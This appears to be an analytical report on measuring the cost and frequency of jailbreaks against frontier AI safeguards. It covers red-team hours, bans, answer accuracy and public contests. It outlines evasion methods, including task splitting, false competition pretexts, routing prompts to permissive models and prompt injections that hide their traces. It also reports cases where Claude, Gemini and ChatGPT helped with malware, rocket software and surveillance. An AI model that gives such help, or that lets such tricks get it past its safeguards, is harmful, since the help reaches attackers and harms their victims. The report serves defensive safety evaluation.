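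What a developer spends on computing to test its safeguards is a poor guide to what an attacker would need to spend to break them. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would cost more than $700,000 at an assumed price of $1 per hour. The best attack it found completed 10.0% of the tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark before OpenAI added more protections, and none afterwards. Yet AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks within hours. OpenAI's search was larger than an attacker's would need to be because it was trying to find as many weaknesses as it could, rather than just one.

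How quickly do automated attacks succeed, when they do? Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an answer as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models found it harmful. In the most successful type of attack on Fable 5, a program revised its prompts over up to three steps. About half of the successes came at the first step, 247 out of 477. (The judges confirmed only 393 jailbreaks for this attack, so the split is approximate.)

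As with the repeated attempts on Opus 4.5, the early successes probably came from the easiest requests. Three steps are also too few to show what a patient attacker could do with a hundred. Franco didn't model the filters and monitoring that surround the models in real products, and nobody has checked a large sample of the judges' verdicts by hand. The result suggests that an attacker who will accept any harmful answer often gets one quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about an attacker who needs one particular answer that the developer has worked hard to block.

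### Two kinds of skill

An attacker needs to know about language models to get past the safeguards, and about the harmful subject, such as virology or software security, to use the answers. Someone who doesn't know the subject may ask for the wrong thing or fail to notice a wrong answer. OpenAI says AISI's team combined both kinds of expertise when it tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025.

The seven hours mostly measure skill with language models. AISI counts the time an expert red-teamer needs to find an attack that makes the model comply with a large share of the harmful requests. It warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because the measure doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Any laboratory work, or breaking into a real company, would take additional time.

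A virologist who has never jailbroken a model could need far longer than seven hours. AISI expects the same of novices in general but hasn't published a measurement. A skilled jailbreaker who knows no biology might get the answers in seven hours but be unable to act on them. The model can supply some of the missing knowledge. By late 2025, every frontier model AISI tested did better than human experts on AISI's questions about fixing failed experiments. As models get better at explaining the subject, attackers need to know less about it, and more of the protection has to come from the safeguards.

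Skill with language models can also be taught. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

### What the hours depend on

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and there are several reasons to agree with him.

Published times depend partly on chance, because each usually comes from a single search by a single team. Suppose testers have the same probability of finding a jailbreak in every hour they work. A search that took seven hours would then be compatible with an average as low as 2.3 hours or as high as 136. (With the lower average, only 5% of searches would last seven hours or more, and with the higher one, only 5% would end within seven hours.) A second team might finish in a few hours or still be working three weeks later. A gap as large as the one between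 ten minutes and seven hours probably reflects a real difference, but a gap between six hours and seven is not evidence of one.

Experienced teams also reuse what they learned from earlier attacks. OpenAI says its private testers build up knowledge and techniques over many launches. AISI's experts have been testing safeguards since 2023, and Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders improve. Breaking safeguards took roughly seven hours in 2025 and six hours for GPT-5.5 in 2026, but this doesn't show that safeguards stopped improving, because safeguards and attackers may both have become much better. The two results also come from different fields, biology and cybersecurity.

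Extra access can greatly shorten the search for a way past the safeguards. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A criminal with an ordinary account sees little more than a refusal, and may lose the account after too many refusals. In this respect, the published hours probably underestimate the time a real attacker would need, although nobody has published a test of the same team with and without the extra access.

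The reported time also depends on which result the testers count as success. With Fable 5, they had single answers after a few hours, and about two days later they sometimes had several steps of a task. They did not find an attack that reliably completed a long malicious task, so the time for that can only be reported as "more than" the hours they worked. Team size matters too, because six hours of testing by four people may be 24 hours of labour, and news reports seldom make clear which figure they are giving.

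The time to the first jailbreak doesn't show how many others there are. A system might have 100 separate weaknesses, each of which would take an average of 700 hours to find if it were the only one. Testers would find the first after seven hours on average. If the developer fixed it, the next would take an average of 7.07 hours, so the fix would achieve almost nothing. Another system might also take an average of seven hours to jailbreak but have only one weakness, so fixing it would solve the problem.

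Some evidence suggests that real systems can be closer to the system with a hundred weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Their article doesn't name the models or give the hours spent. AISI's experience with GPT-5.6, where every round of fixes was followed by another universal jailbreak, is also consistent with many weaknesses.

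But a hundred jailbreaks made from the same few techniques reveal fewer than a hundred separate weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves note that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. A more informative test would record how long the same team takes to find the next jailbreak after each fix. The fixes are working if that time increases with each round.

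### What would seven hours cost a criminal group?

The institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star. Over about 1,650 working hours, that is about £88 an hour, so seven hours of an expert's time cost about £615, or roughly $830. The table applies the same hourly rate to other assumptions.

| Work | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a jailbreak that is already public | 10 minutes | £15 |
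| One expert developing a new jailbreak | 7 | £615 |
| Four experts working together for seven hours | 28 | £2,460 |
| One person who is ten times slower | 70 | £6,150 |
| One person who is a hundred times slower | 700 | £61,500 |

These figures cover only wages, not computing, replacement accounts or the years the expert spent learning. A criminal group would also have to pay extra for the risk of prison. Some of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, but even at $2 million a year, seven hours of work would cost only about $8,500. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than finding one of the few people who can do the work and would do it for criminals.

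Whether these sums would deter anyone depends on the threat model. OpenAI's cyber safeguards are meant to prevent disasters such as a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking. A group with the means to attempt that wouldn't be put off by £615, or even £61,500. OpenAI also wants to stop small, poorly funded groups from attacking many weakly protected targets. Having to do 700 hours of work might make some other crime more attractive to those groups.

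The estimate so far assumes that the attacker finds a universal jailbreak. OpenAI says that serious cyber help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. This is true if a single failure ruins the whole attempt. With a 95% chance of getting through each exchange, the chance of getting through all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the attacker would need about 170 attempts on average. If the attacker can retry a blocked exchange and continue, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of exchanges. At ten minutes each, 100 exchanges would take about 17 hours. Developers can push attackers towards the exponential case by suspending accounts after repeated violations, so that a blocked request sets the attacker back by more than one retry.

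### Why the cost collapses when attackers share

Developing a jailbreak is expensive compared with using one. If D is the cost of developing it, N the number of people who use it and c the cost for each of them to apply it, the cost per user is D/N + c. For the attacker in the table who is a hundred times slower, D is £61,500. With 1,000 users and £15 for applying the jailbreak, the cost per user is about £77. The users also don't need the developer's skill. Someone who knows a lot about viruses could buy or copy the jailbreak without knowing anything about language models.

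Barton-Cooper and Gleave recall Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher with no legitimate, well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on a black market. A seller can recover development costs from many buyers, so even a jailbreak that takes months to find could be worth the effort.

When attackers share a jailbreak, the developer can get hold of it too. When OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on Astra, none produced a qualifying exploit on its benchmark. A jailbreak posted on social media may therefore stop working quickly, while one sold quietly to a few trusted buyers may last longer but spreads the time and money spent finding it over fewer people. The time and money per user depend on how many people can use the jailbreak before the developer notices and fixes the weakness, so for a shared jailbreak the developer's response time may matter more than the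 seven hours it took to find.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't fix the copies people already have. AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove these models' trained refusals, and users can switch off any separate monitoring. Models of a given capability also become cheaper to build over time, so AISI doesn't expect safeguards to keep dangerous abilities out of reach forever. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay cheap, widespread misuse, giving society time to strengthen its defences.

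## Do high success rates in research reflect what real attackers can do?

Real attackers may risk having their accounts closed or being reported to the police, but safeguard testers don't, because they have the developer's permission. However, a test usually ends after a few days, while a real attacker can keep trying for months. Whether a research result overstates or understates the danger therefore depends partly on who is attacking, and developers design safeguards with several kinds of attackers in mind.

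| Attacker | Skill | Money and patience | What detection would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice acting alone | Knows little about language models or the harmful subject | One subscription and some free time | The only account, and possibly arrest |
| Skilled criminal | Knows hacking or fraud, and can learn to jailbreak | Will invest what the crime can earn back | Little, if the accounts are stolen |
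| Organised group | Can train some members as specialists | Can pay for equipment and keep trying for years | Some accounts, which the group can replace |
| State | Employs experts in both fields | Can pay full-time staff | Exposure of the operation, but rarely arrest |

A safeguard can work well against one kind of attacker and fail to stop another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company built its biology classifier mainly to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known weapons. When two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study and redesign toxins, the classifier let most of their work through by design, because the same research can lead to new medicines.

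Technical skill is also becoming a poor way to tell attackers apart. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how well they get AI to run the many steps of an attack (orchestration), not in technical skill. The most common use, found in 67.3% of the accounts, was making offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist using a set of AI agents targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and breached at least 14.

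### Which real cases needed a jailbreak?

Some large operations needed no jailbreak. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas, which had talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation that Anthropic sampled. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries and write emails for a scheme to get around European trade controls, and each request was mundane on its own. An attack success rate (ASR) can't reflect such cases, because the attackers had no refusal to overcome.

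Other attackers did run into refusals, but got further by splitting up the work. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor building surveillance malware, but its safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the project into small pieces and spread them over later sessions. A group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen also hid their purpose and divided their work between sessions. The safeguards blocked many of their requests, but Claude still helped write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired one, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

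OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the same habit among malware developers. ChatGPT refused their openly malicious requests, so they asked for harmless-looking components and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that this gave them abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. Splitting up a task is a jailbreak if the safeguards should have stopped the whole task, but a test that sends each task as a single request can't detect it.

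Some of the jailbreaks in real cases were very simple. Google saw Gemini refuse to help an attacker find weaknesses in a compromised system. When the attacker claimed to be in a hacking competition, Gemini helped, and the attacker reused the excuse for several weeks. In a Chinese police surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

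The clearest evidence of organised jailbreaking comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of two rival Boko Haram factions. According to ADF Magazine, Juelich found that AI had helped members plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosives, and that users had got past some safeguards. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign operatives ran repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, where commanders learned how to jailbreak. One session was for about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. These accounts rely on former members' memories, so they are good evidence that the training took place, but weaker evidence of how many answers required a jailbreak or how many were correct.

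Attackers can also avoid a working safeguard by using a different model. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to alter the chikungunya virus, including how well it spreads and evades immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had built a system that sent prompts to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

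In another case, the classifiers limited a bird-flu researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. A test of the strongest models would have correctly shown that the safeguards held in both cases, but the users still got help from AI.

Refusals can have the same limited effect outside biology. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI notes in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that such actors may use different AI models at different points in their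 work.

Even together, these cases give a distorted picture of misuse. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and a company can only report what it notices, so someone with a universal jailbreak and an inconspicuous account would not appear in its reports. Only one of Anthropic's cases involved Claude Fable 5 or the Mythos models, and in that case another company was copying a model's abilities. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but Anthropic's cases go back to December 2025, and Fable 5 only came out in June 2026.

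### Why research can overstate the danger

In most research, a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power. A real attacker can also lose their account if the developer catches a failed attempt, which makes a large difference even when the developer catches only a few.

Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and the developer closes the attacker's account after one in ten failures. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 9.9% chance of losing the account (a tenth of 99%). Otherwise the attacker tries again. The attacker therefore succeeds before losing the account about 9% of the time, or 1 / (1 + 9.9). A tester who could make 1,000 attempts with the same attack and no risk of a ban would almost certainly succeed.

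A person with ten accounts is much more likely to succeed than a person with one. If each account has an independent 9.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.092)^10, or about 62%. The table also covers stricter developers and a more determined attacker with 29 accounts, the number that one Bangladeshi operator rotated through to mass-produce fake news with Claude.

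| Failures that close the account | One account | Ten accounts | 29 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 9% | 62% | 94% |
| One in two | 2% | 18% | 44% |
| Every one | 1% | 10% | 25% |

Developers can do better than these figures if they recognise that several accounts belong to one person and close them all together. But some attackers have far more than 29 accounts. Anthropic accuses the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to train its own models on Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of them, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, which made the activity look as if it came from the keys' legitimate owners. Bans are therefore a serious obstacle for a novice with one account, but a much smaller one for a criminal who can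 buy or steal more.

Testers may also have information that attackers lack, as AISI did when it could see how OpenAI's classifiers had labelled each attempt. Many studies also attack only one layer of a product's safeguards. If an attack gets past a model's refusals 40% of the time and past a classifier 5% of the time, it will get past both 2% of the time if the two layers fail independently. If the same disguise works on both, the rate could be as high as 5%. In either case, a paper that reports the 40% greatly overstates the attacker's chances against the full product.

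Researchers can also overstate the danger by counting detailed answers that nobody has checked for accuracy.

### How much does jailbreaking degrade the answers?

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of jailbroken models' answers without having to grade harmful ones. They took questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them. They instructed some models to refuse the topic and trained others to refuse it. They also reworded harmless math problems to be about bombs, which triggered a model's existing safety training. Then they applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers.

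The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak counts only the questions the model answered, so the tax measures answer quality separately from the success rate. All the jailbreaks got models to answer mathematics questions they had learned to refuse, but the worst one had a tax of 92%. If a model normally gets 90 of 100 questions right, a tax of 92% leaves about seven correct answers. A study that counted every reply as a success could report an ASR of 100% for the same jailbreak. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so a high success rate alone doesn't show whether the attacker got a useful answer.

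The models in that study were versions of Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the measurement at Anthropic on five newer Claude models. They used five sets of multiple-choice science questions and 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers rather than academic papers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

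When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting lost only 7.7%. Much of the difference came from complicated jailbreaks that kept the weaker models from understanding the question. As models improve, developers can therefore rely less on jailbreaks making answers less accurate, and Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this effect when arguing that a model is safe.

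Even 7.7% probably overstates the accuracy loss for a skilled attacker, because it is an average over 28 jailbreaks and an attacker needs only the best one. The strongest was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique that AISI introduced in February 2026. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers, it also got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier. Versions that were better at evading the classifier didn't produce worse answers.

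The loss is larger for work that takes reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mostly needed recall. In an experiment with an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. That figure may matter more than the others for cybercrime, where attackers increasingly give the model a whole job rather than a question. But it comes from a single preliminary experiment, and the main results cover only one company's models and harmless questions.

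### Why research can understate it

A very low success rate can be enough for an attacker who has more time than the testers. Anthropic describes a laboratory that wanted to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to train its own model. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. The vast majority failed, so the ASR in this trial was low, but the laboratory then used the few techniques that had worked in a much larger campaign.

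Attackers also learn from one another. Researchers who track extremist channels on Telegram told DW, the German broadcaster, that they had seen members share prompts and links to conversations, discuss how to get the answers they wanted from chatbots, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Former Boko Haram commanders described dedicated AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A test of a novice using a chatbot alone would not measure the help that such a team can give a new member.

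Tests that rely on manually written prompts also miss automated searches like AISI's. Zhu and colleagues got 135 variants of Boundary Point Jailbreaking from one run against Anthropic's classifiers.

Many tests are also easier on safeguards than real use is, because they consist of single messages. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain very vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation. Single-message tests resemble attacks that use agents even less. In the espionage campaign against about thirty organisations that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude's coding tool do an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

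Open-weight models are much easier to break than the closed models that most safeguard tests concern. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a September 2026 comparison of six models by Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies. People wrote 1,849 single-message prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model classified a response as a violation if it had an offensive cyber purpose and was specific enough to act on.

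The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 814. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts. Scale has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing, but the judge alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The two rates under 1% also suggest that the judge rarely mistakes a refusal for a violation, although partial answers are harder to judge.

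Scale's 44% is almost certainly lower than the success rate an attacker could achieve with the open-weight model. The test allowed one message per prompt, while someone who has downloaded a model can keep trying without risking a ban. They can also retrain it to drop its refusals, which Wang and colleagues say generally takes only a few rounds of fine-tuning. If the open-weight model can do the job, a refusal from a closed model barely hinders the attacker. Oathout and colleagues therefore argue against refusing harmless questions, because refusals deprive defenders of help while attackers can use another model.

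### From would-be attackers to correct answers

A made-up example shows how these factors combine. Suppose 1,000 people want a dangerous answer from a closed model. Of these, 5% have a jailbreak that works, half of those avoid a ban long enough to use it, and 30% of those who use it get a correct answer. On average, 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5 people would get a correct answer.

If someone publishes the jailbreak and 60% of the 1,000 people now have it, the number rises to 90. A laboratory test would give the same ASR before and after publication, because neither the model nor the technique has changed.

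The developer's response can undo most of that increase. If better monitoring cuts the share of people with the jailbreak who avoid a ban from half to 5%, the number falls from 90 to 9. In this example, better answers matter less than wider access. If the jailbreak tax drops from 33.1% to 7.7%, as it did between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the share of correct answers rises from 30% to about 41%, and the original figure of 7.5 people rises to about 10.

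An open-weight model nearly removes two of the obstacles, because almost everyone can get around its refusals and nobody can be banned from using it. Even if it answers correctly only 10% of the time, about 100 of the 1,000 people will get what they wanted, more than the 90 who got it from the better model with a public jailbreak.

All these percentages are invented, and the real ones would depend on each other. For example, a public jailbreak attracts people with less knowledge, who are probably worse at getting a correct answer. The calculation also leaves out how many people could have found the same information elsewhere, and how many could go on to use it.

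### Should testers imitate real attackers or assume the worst?

Wang and colleagues, who also work at Scale AI, argue that red-teaming research should concentrate on realistic threat models and whole systems. They distinguish between the model, the product built on it, and the system, which also includes monitoring, staff and users. Testing the model alone doesn't measure a developer's ability to detect and ban attackers. For closed models, they want researchers to assume that an attacker can send only a limited number of queries before the developer bans the attacker or fixes the weakness.

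For an open-weight model, they want researchers to assume that the attacker can fine-tune it. Many academic attacks fit neither open-weight nor closed models. These attacks need the model's weights, which attackers on a closed model don't have, and they search laboriously for a prompt that gets past refusals, even though someone with the weights could train the refusals away.

CSET also argues that how much a model helps a hacker depends on the hacker's expertise, how they use the model, and the network under attack, and that testing the model by itself leaves out the network.

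The argument for worst-case testing is that it finds flaws before attackers do. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, so a flaw is worth finding even if only a tester with unusual access could find it today. A tester who had to stop when the first account was closed, after about nine attempts in the earlier example, would miss many weaknesses that an operator with 5,000 accounts would find. Wang and colleagues partly agree. They think attacks that use a model's weights can help a developer strengthen the model before offering it as a closed service.

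Realistic threat models also go out of date. In October 2025, OpenAI described hackers who mainly wanted to speed up routine work. By the following spring, one activist was running a campaign against 42 organisations. A developer that tested only against the attackers it knew about in 2025 would have been poorly prepared.

Worst-case testing is therefore the better way to look for flaws, but its success rates are a poor estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Developers can get a better estimate by retrying the jailbreaks that testers found from ordinary accounts, with every safeguard and the usual bans in place, and having experts check the answers. This takes much less work than the original testing because the testers already have the jailbreaks.

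## Which testers find which weaknesses?

To find jailbreaks for such a retest, developers rely on their own staff, contracted specialists, government institutes, public contests, bug bounties (which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses under set rules) and, increasingly, AI models that attack other models. These testers differ in what they know and what access they get, so one group may succeed where another finds nothing.

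OpenAI's recent tests show this in both directions. On GPT-5.6, AISI's experts found jailbreaks that the company's enormous automated search had missed. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks, while four private organisations found none that qualified. (A qualifying jailbreak had to clear a higher bar than OpenAI's own finds did, so the second contrast is less sharp than it looks.)

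| Tester | What they know best | Usual access | What they found in one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | How the company built the model and its safeguards | Any version, with or without safeguards | New jailbreaks of Astra that gave some help with exploits |
| Contracted specialists and domain experts | Jailbreaking, or a subject such as virology | Whatever the developer agrees to, often before release | No qualifying jailbreak of Astra |
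| Government institutes | Jailbreaking and the harmful subjects | Sometimes very deep, including the monitors' reasoning | Universal jailbreaks in every round on GPT-5.6 |
| Contests and bounties | Anything from nothing to a great deal | Usually close to what a customer sees | Two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts before Fable 5's release |
| AI attackers | Whatever they learned in training | Many tries, often with extra feedback | Working prompt injections in 84% of one test's scenarios |

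### How OpenAI chooses and briefs outside testers

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran its external red-teaming up to late 2024. The company starts with threat models, asking what could go wrong in each area it wants to test, who could be harmed and who might cause the harm. Staff pick the first areas because they know what the new model is likely to be good at, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list. OpenAI chooses testers to suit those areas. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and bias in pictures mattered more.

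OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers get and through which interface. A programming interface lets them send large numbers of automated prompts, while the ordinary app is closest to what customers experience.

OpenAI's instructions to testers depend on how much it already knows about the risks. When it is looking for unknown risks, it lets them choose what to try. One such risk was that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the user's voice unprompted, which a test written in advance would probably have missed. In more structured campaigns, OpenAI assigns topics and provides a threat model and a reporting format. Testers record each prompt and answer, rate the risk and explain the rating.

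Afterwards, OpenAI has to decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. It can also turn findings into tests that are easy to rerun. For DALL-E 3, it took the testers' prompts, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used a classifier to check that the system refused or safely reworded the bad ones.

The paper also lists limits and risks of this kind of testing. The results describe one version of a model at one time and may not hold after an update. The work is expensive, and reading harmful material can hurt the people who do it. A new jailbreak can help attackers if it leaks. Testers who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge how risky an answer is. Since testers choose their own prompts, their findings don't show how often a failure would occur in ordinary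 use.

### Expertise from outside the company

Microsoft set up its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026 to fill gaps in its own team's knowledge. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, finding many of the highest-risk failures takes specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully supply.

The alliance has two parts. In the first, Microsoft gives money to 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on how they use it. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), and NYU (2026) announced the same amount. If all 18 labs received that much, the total would be $450,000, a little over two years' pay for one of AISI's best-paid experts. The labs choose their own research questions,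 so they should not be counted as 18 red teams for Microsoft's products.

The second part is closer to safeguard testing. Microsoft is building a network of specialists who can join its red team for work on particular attacks, languages or technical fields. The alliance is evidence of what Microsoft thinks it lacks, but the announcement reports no findings from either part, so it doesn't yet show what outsiders can find.

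Professional hackers who test companies' networks are another source of outside skill. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) argues that they already know how to imitate a realistic adversary, agree on formal rules with a system's owner and build tools for repeatable tests. AI specialists know more about how models fail, including weaknesses that a developer can't simply patch. The paper argues for merging the two traditions, but it doesn't test whether merged teams find more weaknesses.

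Government institutes can test several companies' models, which makes comparisons easier. In the US, this institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI's undated post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports an earlier finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. Companies also want help with testing methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announces that Microsoft will work with CAISI to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing.

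### What thousands of contestants found

Gray Swan ran what was then the largest public red-teaming contest in March and April 2025. AISI was the main sponsor and settled appeals, and CAISI's predecessor helped judge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make 22 AI models break their rules in 44 scenarios, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The attacks included prompt injections and direct requests from a malicious user. Gray Swan used the successful ones to build its Agent Red Teaming benchmark.

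Gray Swan (2025) reported low success rates per attempt for every model, from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o's rate was 2.41%.

The best contestants did far better than these averages suggest. The top five each succeeded on exactly 924 different combinations of model and scenario. Since 924 is 21 × 44, each of them had probably broken all 44 scenarios on 21 of the 22 models. The 1.47% rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore mostly reflects how many failed drafts and weak ideas a crowd produces, and is a poor measure of what a skilled and patient person could do to the model.

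A second contest, in late 2025, covered only prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and keep its final message from revealing the attack. The table shows some of the success rates. Its last column comes from a later experiment, in which the organisers reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks against every model (slightly fewer for Kimi K2, which can't read images).

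| Model | Contest attempts that succeeded | Selected attacks that worked on the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2, with thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had attack success rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most models, so the ranking probably isn't due to differences in who attacked each one. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because a few skilled people contributed much of the total, and the organisers asked companies to switch off any filters around their models.

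Contests may also be drawing on a shrinking pool of testers. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking chatbots, and Gray Swan's chief executive says that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. In October 2026, the company launched a contest with $300,000 in prizes and offered training for beginners. If nobody wins such a contest, the safeguards may be strong, or too few of the right people may have entered.

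Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, with vetted testers and sometimes unguarded models. Some of those testers come from the public contests. The top ten contestants of spring 2025 won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI.

### Attacks on strong models carry over to weaker ones

The late 2025 rerun included 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model. On each of the other models, 44% to 81% of them succeeded. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. CAISI, which helped design the analysis, highlights this asymmetry, and the spring contest had shown a similar pattern.

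An attack that gets past a strong model should usually get past weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that such attacks exploit weaknesses in how models in general follow instructions, while attacks on weak models can rely on simpler tricks. The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern because there were only 44 attacks, and contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which makes attacks look more transferable than they are. Attacks also don't work every time, even on the model they first broke.

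Testers with limited time should therefore develop attacks on the strongest model available and then try them on the others. The finding is also a reason to be cautious about testing a weaker model in place of a stronger one. In the large public contest before Fable 5's release, contestants attacked the weaker Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. Nobody has shown that jailbreaks follow the same pattern as prompt injections, but if they do, attacks developed on Opus 4.8 would be a poor sample of what could work on Fable 5.

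### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

AI attackers used to have a narrow range of strategies. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) noted that automated methods easily produced many attacks, but tended to repeat known strategies or invent new ones that didn't work. OpenAI tried to solve this with much more training in GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders learn by competing.

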